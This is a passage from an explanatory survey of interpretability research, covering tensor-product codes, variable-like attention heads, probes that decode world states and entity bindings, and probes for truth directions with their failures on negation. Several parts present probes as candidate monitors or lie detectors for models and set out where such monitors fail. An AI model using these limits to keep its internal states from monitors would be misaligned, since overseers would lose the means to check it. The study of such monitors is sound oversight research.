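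However, McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the formula. The networks' training data may have included them many times. Other studies have found that networks often make mistakes when a word that appeared only as a subject in training, such as "hedgehog", appears as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop orderly codes only for combinations in its training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerned the ability to handle new combinations, so these results answer only part of it.

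### What a good fit leaves open

DISCOVER depends on an analyst who already knows what structure to look for. McCoy and colleagues wrote a separate set of roles for each GPT-OSS task, using inputs generated from templates. In five of the six tasks, the set of roles that worked best was also the largest, and a formula with more roles has more numbers to adjust. But the number of roles can't fully explain the results. In the letter experiments, a scheme that defined a letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles and did worse than the two-ended position scheme, which had 21. An earlier version of DISCOVER learned the roles itself, but only for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time.

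The fitted formula can also contain distinctions the network lacks. If a network recorded only positions counted from the left, a formula with roles counted from both ends would still fit it perfectly, since the count from the right could go unused. Anyone using DISCOVER to list what a model represents would have to remove roles until accuracy dropped, which McCoy and colleagues didn't do.

A good fit also doesn't mean that the network multiplies fillers by roles. McCoy and colleagues make no claim about how the vectors arise, and the formula leaves out a good deal of what is in them. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the formula to representations of simple sentences. It explained over 90% of the variation in the embeddings from three embedding models and over 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models. The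 rest could be noise or could represent something else.

Still, the formula helps explain why other methods work. Zhang and McCoy used it to calculate linear probes instead of training them. They reversed W, unbound a role and compared the result with the filler vectors. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones, which suggests that probes for the subject and the object read the same word codes from different roles. The result also shows that a sentence embedding can record who did what to whom, even though cosine similarity is a poor guide to such differences.

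Researchers have proposed several other ways of binding vectors, but most of the major ones are special cases of the formula, so DISCOVER can't tell them apart. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a more surprising alternative, found in recurrent networks trained to repeat lists of symbols. Large networks stored each position in its own set of directions, but the smallest ones stored every position in the same directions at different scales. It's as if Q were 4 and M were 7, and the network wrote "Q M" as 4.7 and "M Q" as 7.4.

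In the smallest networks, swapping symbols along separate directions never worked, while edits based on scale worked 83–87% of the time. A code that marks roles by scale can still fit the tensor product formula if each role's vector is a single number, such as 1 or 0.1. But these vectors are multiples of one another, so exact unbinding is impossible. A successful fit therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the roles, even if the network can read the list.

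### Reasoning with variables

DISCOVER describes the codes but not the steps that use them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced such steps in Llama-3-70B. They gave it two examples of a pattern made from random words, then an unfinished third. After "moss lamp moss" and "tin road tin", "fig sand" should continue with "fig". After "moss lamp lamp" and "tin road road", it should continue with "sand". The words have no useful associations, so the model has to work out the pattern. It was right 95% of the time.

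Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads, which each carry out attention separately within a layer. Early heads compare the third word of each example with the first two and pass on the position of the match. This marks "moss" as "same as the first word", and the mark works much like a variable. Middle heads use these marks to predict which variable comes next. Late heads look up the word that the variable stands for in the unfinished example, here "fig".

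The researchers tested this account with pairs of prompts such as "moss lamp moss" and "lamp moss moss", in which the same final word plays a different part. Transplanting the relevant activations from one prompt into the other shifted the model's answer towards the pattern of the prompt they came from. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling less important heads had a comparable effect only when almost all of them were disabled.

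Later experiments on 13 models found similar mechanisms in three of four model families, with weaker evidence in GPT-2. Wessel found in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* that the mechanism is already working before models can perform the task well. Transplanting activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%.

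The outputs of the early and middle heads also contained traces of the particular words, so these variables are less abstract than those in a computer program. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

### Whether this vindicates symbols

McCoy and colleagues take their results as evidence against the view that successful networks make symbols unnecessary. They also reject the view that networks simply implement a symbolic system, because the match is only approximate. They favour Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approximate symbolic systems. The imperfect match may be useful, since much of ordinary language doesn't follow strict rules. But a simple program could perform all the tasks they tested perfectly, so their experiments can't show how networks combine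 rules with looser patterns.

Griffiths and colleagues, who include McCoy, draw a different lesson from the success of neural networks. The classic evidence that human minds use symbols is that people combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn quickly. Networks can now do much of this too. Even GPT-2 used a grammatical structure absent from its training data in about 67% of the sentences it generated. If systems that aren't built from symbols can do these things, people's ability to do them is weak evidence for symbols in the mind.

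On this reading, symbols still describe the problems that minds solve, such as learning a grammar, and networks better explain how minds solve them. Griffiths and colleagues point out that networks learn from language and code, which symbolic systems helped produce. They also note that people often break formal rules, for example by judging an argument valid because they agree with its conclusion.

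The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Griffiths and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't establish that a mind uses symbols, and they call for research into how closely the internal workings of networks resemble symbolic systems. DISCOVER provides some of that research. Its results weaken the argument against symbols in minds, because the networks that supposedly work without symbols contain something similar, but they don't show that brains do too. McCoy and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to look for tensor products in recordings of brain activity.

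## Decoding a described situation as a list of propositions

Readers infer facts that a text doesn't state. If a chest contains only a key and you take the key, readers know that the chest is now empty. Several research groups have trained probes to recover such facts from activations, hoping to write out the whole situation as a list of propositions.

### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early attempt at this in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, using two language models, BART and T5, and two kinds of text. One listed the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other came from TextWorld, which generates text adventure games in which a player explores rooms and handles objects.

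To test whether the first beaker ends up with two units of green liquid, they ran the sentence "the first beaker has 2 green" through the model and averaged the resulting activations into one vector. They did the same with the activations at the words that introduced the first beaker in the original text. A linear classifier then used the two vectors to label the proposition true or false. In the game, it could also use the label "unknown", since the player might not have looked everywhere. The activations at the words that introduce a beaker can contain information about its final contents because BART and T5 read text with an encoder, where each position receives information from later words as well as earlier ones.

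The table compares the probe on T5 with three baselines. An object counts as correct only if every fact about it is correct.

| | Beakers: objects correct | Beakers: whole situation correct | Game: objects correct | Game: whole situation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
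| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

A probe on a network with random weights gets 64.9% for single beakers, and most beakers evidently keep their original contents, so the 75.5% for T5 is limited evidence that it keeps track of changes. The scores for whole situations are better evidence, though the probe still got most of the beaker situations wrong. T5 seems to have learned much of this from ordinary text, since the probe scored 74.1% for single beakers even when T5 had no extra training on beaker stories.

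Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the activations. They took two texts with the same starting contents, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. In the activations for the first text, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker with those from the other text. No text had produced this combination, but if the vectors describe the beakers, T5 should now treat both as empty. Of the instructions it then generated, 75% made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited texts.

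### Checking that the probe isn't doing the work

Baselines for a probe include an untrained network and the control task, which uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Grammatical information in the activations can't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

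A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a gap of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task are weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe could memorize almost anything. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 widened the gap to 16.6 points and barely lowered its part-of-speech accuracy.

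Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task was larger on the second layer (31.4 points against 26). The first layer may have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to recognize.

Assigning random labels to words only controls for probes memorizing words, so other shortcuts need other controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the real labels among activations from the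 same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they detected more than position.

Li, Nye and Andreas ran a similar check by trying to decode facts about one object from the words for another. With beakers, this did barely better than guessing the most common final state, but in the game it was only one to three percentage points worse than using the words for the right object. The game's facts are apparently spread across the text, so a successful probe at the word "chest" doesn't show that the model stores the chest's contents there.

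Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, propose a stricter baseline for cases where researchers know exactly how the text was produced. They trained a model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, showing it only the first and last positions, then probed for the positions in between. For the baseline, they gave the instructions different meanings, worked out where the robot would have gone, and trained a new probe on the same activations to predict those positions. If the alternative positions are at least as easy for a probe to learn, a higher score on the real ones must be due to something the model learned. They found evidence that the model had learned to represent the real positions, but the method requires knowing what the data would have been under different rules, which is rarely possible for ordinary language.

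### A board recovered from a list of moves

The board game Othello is a cleaner test, because the moves fully determine the position. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. A disc can change colour several times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

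Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random Othello games, written as lists of squares such as "D3, E3", without telling it about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy without the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

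They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than linear probes on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this board, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it predicted. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered board. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, so the model can't have been recalling positions from its training data.

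*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels. New linear probes that labeled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, were right on up to 99.6% of squares.

A small example shows why the labels matter. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Black discs then appear as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white discs as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0). A linear probe's score at (0, 0) is therefore the average of its scores for the two black cases, and also the average of its scores for the two white cases, so it can't give both black cases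 a positive score and both white cases a negative one. It can separate "mine" from "yours" using the first number alone.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02.

From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses shortcuts late in the game, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its moves at that stage, so it seems to use both that representation and the shortcuts.

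### A probe with separate squares and colours

The linear probe for Othello has 192 unrelated directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. It relates "D3 is mine" no more closely to "D3 is yours" than to "F6 is empty". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced this probe with one based on the role-filler formula, with squares as roles and labels as fillers.

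Their probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each label, and a table of weights that turns the model's activation into a grid of numbers B. The score for a label on a square is

score = r · B · f

Each square's vector has 52 numbers and each label's has 2, so B has 52 × 2 entries. The activation has 512 numbers, which means that the whole probe has

64×52 + 3×2 + 52×2×512 = 56,582 parameters

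The linear probe has 192 × 512 = 98,304. The new probe achieves the same 99% accuracy with about 57.5% as many.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether the saving arose simply because the 192 directions overlap. They compressed the linear probe with a standard method that doesn't use the division into squares and labels. At the same size as their probe, the compressed probe was only 85% accurate, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. Their probe's vectors for squares also reflect the shape of the board. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board, far more than when they trained the same probe on artificial activations. Edits based on their probe changed the model's moves with almost no errors, even when an edit altered several squares at once.

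This doesn't show that the model itself keeps squares and labels separate, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg don't claim that it does. When a square's vector has 64 numbers, their probe is just the linear probe written another way. They also had to know what structure to look for.

### How a name and a job get the same tag

Othello always has the same 64 squares, but a text can be about anyone. The Greg and Laura example comes from experiments by Feng and colleagues, whose texts draw on 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 jobs. Pairing every name with every country, food and job gives 60 × 71 = 4,260 possible propositions. Recognizing each word on its own takes only 131 directions, but another method must then determine which words go together.

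That method builds on a discovery that Feng and Steinhardt (2023) describe in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They gave LLaMA-30B short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, for example. They found that the activation at a name or country is roughly a sum:

activation = word part + binding part

The word part identifies the word. The binding part works like a tag shared by things that belong together, so Alice and France have matching tags, and so do Bob and Thailand. The model retrieves where Bob lives by matching his tag to a country's tag.

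Suppose activations for Greg and Laura's text have three numbers, with the word part in the first two and the binding part in the third:

| Word | Activation |
|---|---|
| Greg | (2, 0, 1) |
| nurse | (1, 1, 1) |
| Laura | (0, 2, −1) |
| physicist | (3, 1, −1) |

If we subtract the first person's activation from the second person's in many texts with different names and average the results, the word parts cancel, which leaves (0, 0, −2). Adding this to Greg's activation gives (2, 0, −1), and subtracting it from Laura's gives (0, 2, 1). Greg's tag now matches "physicist" and Laura's matches "nurse".

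Feng and Steinhardt made this edit in LLaMA-30B. Before the edit, the model matched people with the right countries at least 99% of the time. When they swapped either the names' tags or the countries' tags, accuracy fell to at most 3%, because the model gave each person the other's country. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

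The tags aren't specific to countries. With three people, the model was 88% accurate when Feng and Steinhardt replaced its tags with averages from other texts of the same kind. It was still 71% accurate with tags from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 33% for guessing. Models don't always use tags, though. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task where the model linked the items directly.

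### From activations to WorksAs(Greg, nurse)

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt combined word recognition and tag matching into a method they call propositional probes, and tested it on Tulu-2-13B, a model based on Llama 2. The method has three parts.

**Recognizing the words.** Four "domain probes" read the activation at every position, one each for names, countries, foods and jobs. The job probe has a direction for each job, which is the average activation for that job minus the average over all jobs. It outputs the job whose direction gives the highest score, or nothing if every score is below a threshold. On the Greg and Laura text, the name probe should respond at "Greg" and "Laura", and the job probe at "nurse" and "physicist".

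**Finding the binding subspace.** The edit that swaps tags uses only the average difference between two people's tags. It doesn't reveal which directions in the activations hold tags in general, or how a name's tag relates to a job's. In real models, the two needn't be identical as they are in the toy example. To find these directions, Feng and colleagues used a method based on the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. On the Greg and Laura text, it would work like this:

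1. Erase the tags by moving each pair to its midpoint. In the toy example, the third number becomes 0 for all four words. The model can no longer tell who has which job, so it gives the right answer a probability of 0.5.
2. Add a small vector x to Greg and subtract it from Laura. Add another small vector y to "nurse" and subtract it from "physicist".
3. Ask for each person's job and record the average probability of the right answer, F(x, y).
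4. Calculate how F responds to changing each entry of x together with each entry of y:

H_ij = ∂²F / ∂x_i ∂y_j

If x changes Greg and Laura in a way unrelated to binding, no choice of y will raise F above 0.5. If x and y give Greg and "nurse" matching tags, F will rise above 0.5. In the toy example, we might find F = 0.5 + 0.2·x₃·y₃. Changing only the names leaves F at 0.5. Setting x₃ and y₃ both to 1 raises F to 0.7, and setting one to 1 and the other to −1 lowers it to 0.3. The only nonzero entry of H is then the 0.2 in the third row and third column, which shows that the third number holds the tags.

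In Tulu, H has 5,120 rows and columns. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 directions with the strongest effect and used them to measure how well two activations s and t match:

similarity(s, t) = Σ σ_k² (u_k·s)(u_k·t)

Here u_k is one of the 50 directions and σ_k is the strength of its effect. They computed H only from texts about where two people live, but also used it for jobs and foods.

**Looking up the pairs.** For each country, food or job that the domain probes find, the program chooses the name with the highest similarity. In the toy example, there is one direction, (0, 0, 1), with strength 0.2:

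| Word found | Similarity to Greg | Similarity to Laura | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.04 | −0.04 | WorksAs(Greg, nurse) |
| physicist | −0.04 | 0.04 | WorksAs(Laura, physicist) |

The lookup works even though the activation at "Greg" contains nothing about nursing, because that activation only needs a tag that the activation at "nurse" can match.

### How accurate the lists are

Greg and Laura's jobs are only illustrative, since the 14 jobs tested did not include "nurse" or "physicist". Each test text gave the country, favourite food and job of two people, six propositions in all. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates such as "Carol lives in Italy." They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the templates as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish.

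Feng and colleagues scored the probe with two measures. Exact match is the share of texts for which the probe decoded all six propositions and no others. The Jaccard index gives partial credit by dividing the number of correctly decoded propositions by the number of distinct propositions in the true and decoded lists combined. If five of the six decoded propositions are right, the lists contain seven distinct propositions, so the index is 5/7, or 0.71. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact directly.

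| Text | Probe: exact match | Probe: Jaccard | Asking the model: exact match | Asking the model: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Feng and colleagues set the probes' thresholds using separate examples of stories and translations, so the tests did not use entirely new kinds of text. But the probes' directions came from the templates alone, and they also worked on text in a different style and language.

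Many of the errors occur in recognizing words rather than in pairing them. In Spanish, the probes found the right set of names in 92% of texts, countries in 88%, jobs in 74% and foods in only 58%. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 35% of texts, so even perfect pairing couldn't raise exact match much above that. Better word probes might improve the Spanish results considerably.

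The binding subspace is still essential. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with 50 random directions, exact match on the templates fell to zero and the Jaccard index to 0.33, the score for getting three of the six pairings right. A subspace they trained directly to swap the tags of two people scored hardly any better.

Feng and colleagues also tested the probes in situations where the model tended to answer incorrectly, and the decoded facts were more accurate than the model's answers. This is a reason to use probes rather than only asking the model, and it makes them a candidate for monitoring models, though only for facts that they can decode.

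That range is still very narrow. The vocabulary is fixed in advance, and the probe infers the relation from the type of word. It can output LivesIn(Greg, Peru) because "Peru" is a country, but it cannot distinguish "Greg lives in Peru" from "Greg has never lived in Peru". Its output therefore shows which person and country the model has linked, but not what relation the model represents between them.

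When a third person was added, swapping tags within the subspace still worked for all three people, but the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. Models may also rely less on these tags in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of nine models, reports that information about the order of items becomes unreliable in the middle of a text, where models depend more on two other mechanisms.

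Even with two people, unusual word order can cause the probe to make errors. When a text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave Bob's country before Alice's, exact match was 44%. Random pairing would give 25%, and pairing by order alone would give 0%. Requiring the probe to give each person a different country raised the figure to 76%. Some of the errors may come from the model itself, which also gave confused answers when asked about some texts with this order.

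### When the facts change

Nobody in these texts moves house or changes jobs, so the probe can build a correct list by collecting every pair the text mentions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when facts change. Its texts describe the contents of seven boxes, then give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

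If a model tracks the contents of every box as it reads, a probe should be able to find every object's location. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word before the answer. For objects the text mentioned, probes that predicted which box each object was in stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%). Probes that predicted whether each object was in the box in question reached nearly 90% (chance is about 50%). The model seems to gather the facts about one box when it needs them, rather than keeping a list for all seven.

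The model also doesn't seem to work through the instructions in order once it has identified the relevant box. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but Tang and colleagues found no such sequence.

They did find out how the model handles removals. When it reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it attaches a tag to "jar" that makes it less likely to name the jar later, whichever box the question is about. This works as long as there is only one jar and it never returns. It should fail in other cases, and Tang and colleagues tested three:

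| Situation | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits the object |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Deleting the tag restored the missing object in 59–74% of failures in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag caused those failures. Deleting the tag helped less with the returning peach, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

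The failed location probes are weaker evidence on their own. Linear probes for black and white discs also failed on Othello until researchers found labels that suited the model. Tang and colleagues tried other positions near the end of the text without better results, but the models could still represent the full contents of the boxes in a form that no linear probe for location can read. The larger model's 1% error rate with the returning peach shows that scale can remove some of these failures. The models also had to answer immediately, and Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps models because each step covers a shorter stretch of text.

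The Othello model probably keeps track of the whole board because it has to predict a move at every step, and any part of the board may affect which moves are legal. A model reading about boxes can put off working out their contents until it reaches the question. T5 encoded some changes to the beakers, but its encoder could use the whole text to compute each beaker's vector, whereas CodeLlama can't revise its activations at earlier words.

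A decoded list can be hard to interpret because propositional probes assemble it from tags at separate words, and the model may never bring those facts together. If a text said that Greg was a nurse and later became a lawyer, the probes would probably output both WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Greg, lawyer), since they have no step that removes outdated pairs. A monitor that reported both would describe what the model had read, but we would still need to find out which job the model represents as current.

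## Directions that separate true statements from false ones

A propositional probe can list every job that a text links to Greg, but it doesn't show which of them he has. To separate true statements from false ones, researchers have looked for a truth direction, a single direction in a model's activations that has true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other. If one exists, we could run any statement through the model and apply a linear probe to the activations at its final period to tell whether the model treats it as true. The same probe would have to work across subjects, from geography and arithmetic to Greg's job.

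There are two main ways to find a candidate direction. One uses statements that people have labelled true or false. The other uses unlabelled pairs of opposite statements.

### The difference between two averages

The simplest method subtracts one average from another:

θ = (mean activation on true statements) − (mean activation on false statements)

Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that subtracting the average activation of false statements from the average activation of true ones can find a better direction than logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe. Suppose that being true adds (1, 0) to an activation and being false subtracts (1, 0), while being about Europe adds (2, 2) and being about anywhere else subtracts (2, 2). True statements then have the activations (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and false ones have (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference between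 the averages is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction in which truth moves an activation.

Logistic regression would find a direction near (1, −1), which classifies all four statements correctly by giving both true ones a score of 1 and both false ones a score of −1, whereas (2, 0) gets two of them wrong. But adding (1, −1) to an activation makes the statement less European as well as more true, so it works less well for interventions. Marks and Tegmark therefore corrected θ for overlapping features when they classified more statements of the same kind, and used it uncorrected for everything else.

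In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark studied Llama-2 models using short statements that were uncontroversially true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." To find where to read the activations, they copied them one at a time between prompts that differed only in whether the last statement was true. Besides those at the city's name and the point where the model answers, the activations that mattered were at the statement's last word and its period.

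In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were over 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary ("The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'"). Marks and Tegmark used directions found from statements about cities to change how the model labeled the Spanish statements. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. In the 13B model, directions found by taking the difference between averages scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Directions found by logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52, although logistic regression classified the same statements about as well. In the 70B model, the gap between the methods was much smaller.

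### A method without labels

Labels are a problem if the aim is to learn what a model knows and people don't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none. It turns each question into two texts, x+ with the answer "Yes" and x− with the answer "No". One of them must be true and the other false. A linear probe followed by the logistic function gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimizes

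[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term penalizes pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. The second term alone would allow a probe to assign 0 to every statement, which the first term rules out.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Total |
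|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show that the probe's outputs are not the model's credences. Training pushes the probe's output towards 0.99 even if the model leans only slightly towards "Yes".

One text also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", a difference unrelated to truth. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text's activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" text's. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they reported accuracy for whichever labelling was more accurate.

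Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt included a misleading series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can also reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions instead of truth. For example, a probe could give x+ a probability of 1 and x− a probability of 0 if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities in every pair would add up to 1 and one of them would be 0, so the total loss would be zero.

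The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using positive and negative film reviews. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the film, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. Label-free methods like this one find whichever feature is most prominent, which isn't always truth. Two others made the same mistakes, so the problem isn't specific to this loss.

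### Why "Paris is not in France" is a hard case

Training a probe on labelled statements doesn't solve the problem either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's labelled probe for LLaMA-30B, using a small neural network rather than a linear probe, as in the original. It was 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from its training data, but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions of the same facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

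The label-free method did no better on pairs of facts and their negations. Its accuracy was 50–57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score because accuracy is computed with whichever labelling scores higher. At one layer, the probe had learned to detect negation, which brings the loss close to its minimum. It gave an average probability of 0.99 to statements without a negation and 0.01 to those with one.

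Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could mistake for truth, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. One of these can cause errors on negated statements. Suppose the activation for a statement about whether a city is in a country has two numbers. The first records how commonly people assert that the city is in the country, ignoring any "not" in the statement, and the second records whether the statement is true.

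| Statement | Activation | Score with θ = (4, 2) | Score with θ = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2, 1) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−2, −1) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | (2, −1) | 6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (−2, 1) | −6 | 2 |

If we use only the first two statements, the difference between the averages is (4, 2), which depends mostly on what people commonly assert. It wrongly labels "Paris is not in France" true and "Paris is not in Japan" false. If we use all four statements, the first number cancels and the difference is (0, 2), which labels all four correctly.

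Real models behave somewhat like this. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability this model gives its text was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. As in the example, training probes on statements together with their opposites made them transfer better, mainly to other negated statements. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely text from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

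Garg (2026) rechecked these results in *How High Is 0.6?* and found support for them. Garg trained classifiers on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements, using counts of short strings of letters and words and no language model. On comparisons of numbers, wording was enough for 97–99% accuracy when the training and test statements came from the same dataset, because a statement that some number is "larger than ninety-eight", for example, is usually false. High probe accuracy in that setting is therefore not evidence of a truth direction. But when Garg trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the wording classifier got 49% and the published probes got 97%. With training on statements about cities and testing on negated Spanish vocabulary, the figures were 50% and 96–99%. The probes must be using something that the model adds to the words, such as its knowledge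 of Spanish.

### Layers, tasks and instructions

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines how far one direction transfers. They trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on facts about cities, on counting cities and on arithmetic. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and always ranking false statements above true ones gives 0.

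In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, it scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers. Early layers apparently represent something like whether the city and country match, and the model works out the effect of "not" later. Someone who probed only one early layer could therefore conclude that the model has no general truth direction. This doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from the last few layers of their model. Their more flexible probe and more varied statements may have contributed to those results.

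Transfer between tasks depended on how many steps it takes to check a statement:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | Simple, negated and combined facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Two-step sums | Three-step sums | Below 0.65 |
| "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", with two cities listed | The same with five cities | 0.57 |
| Five cities | Five cities | 0.82 |

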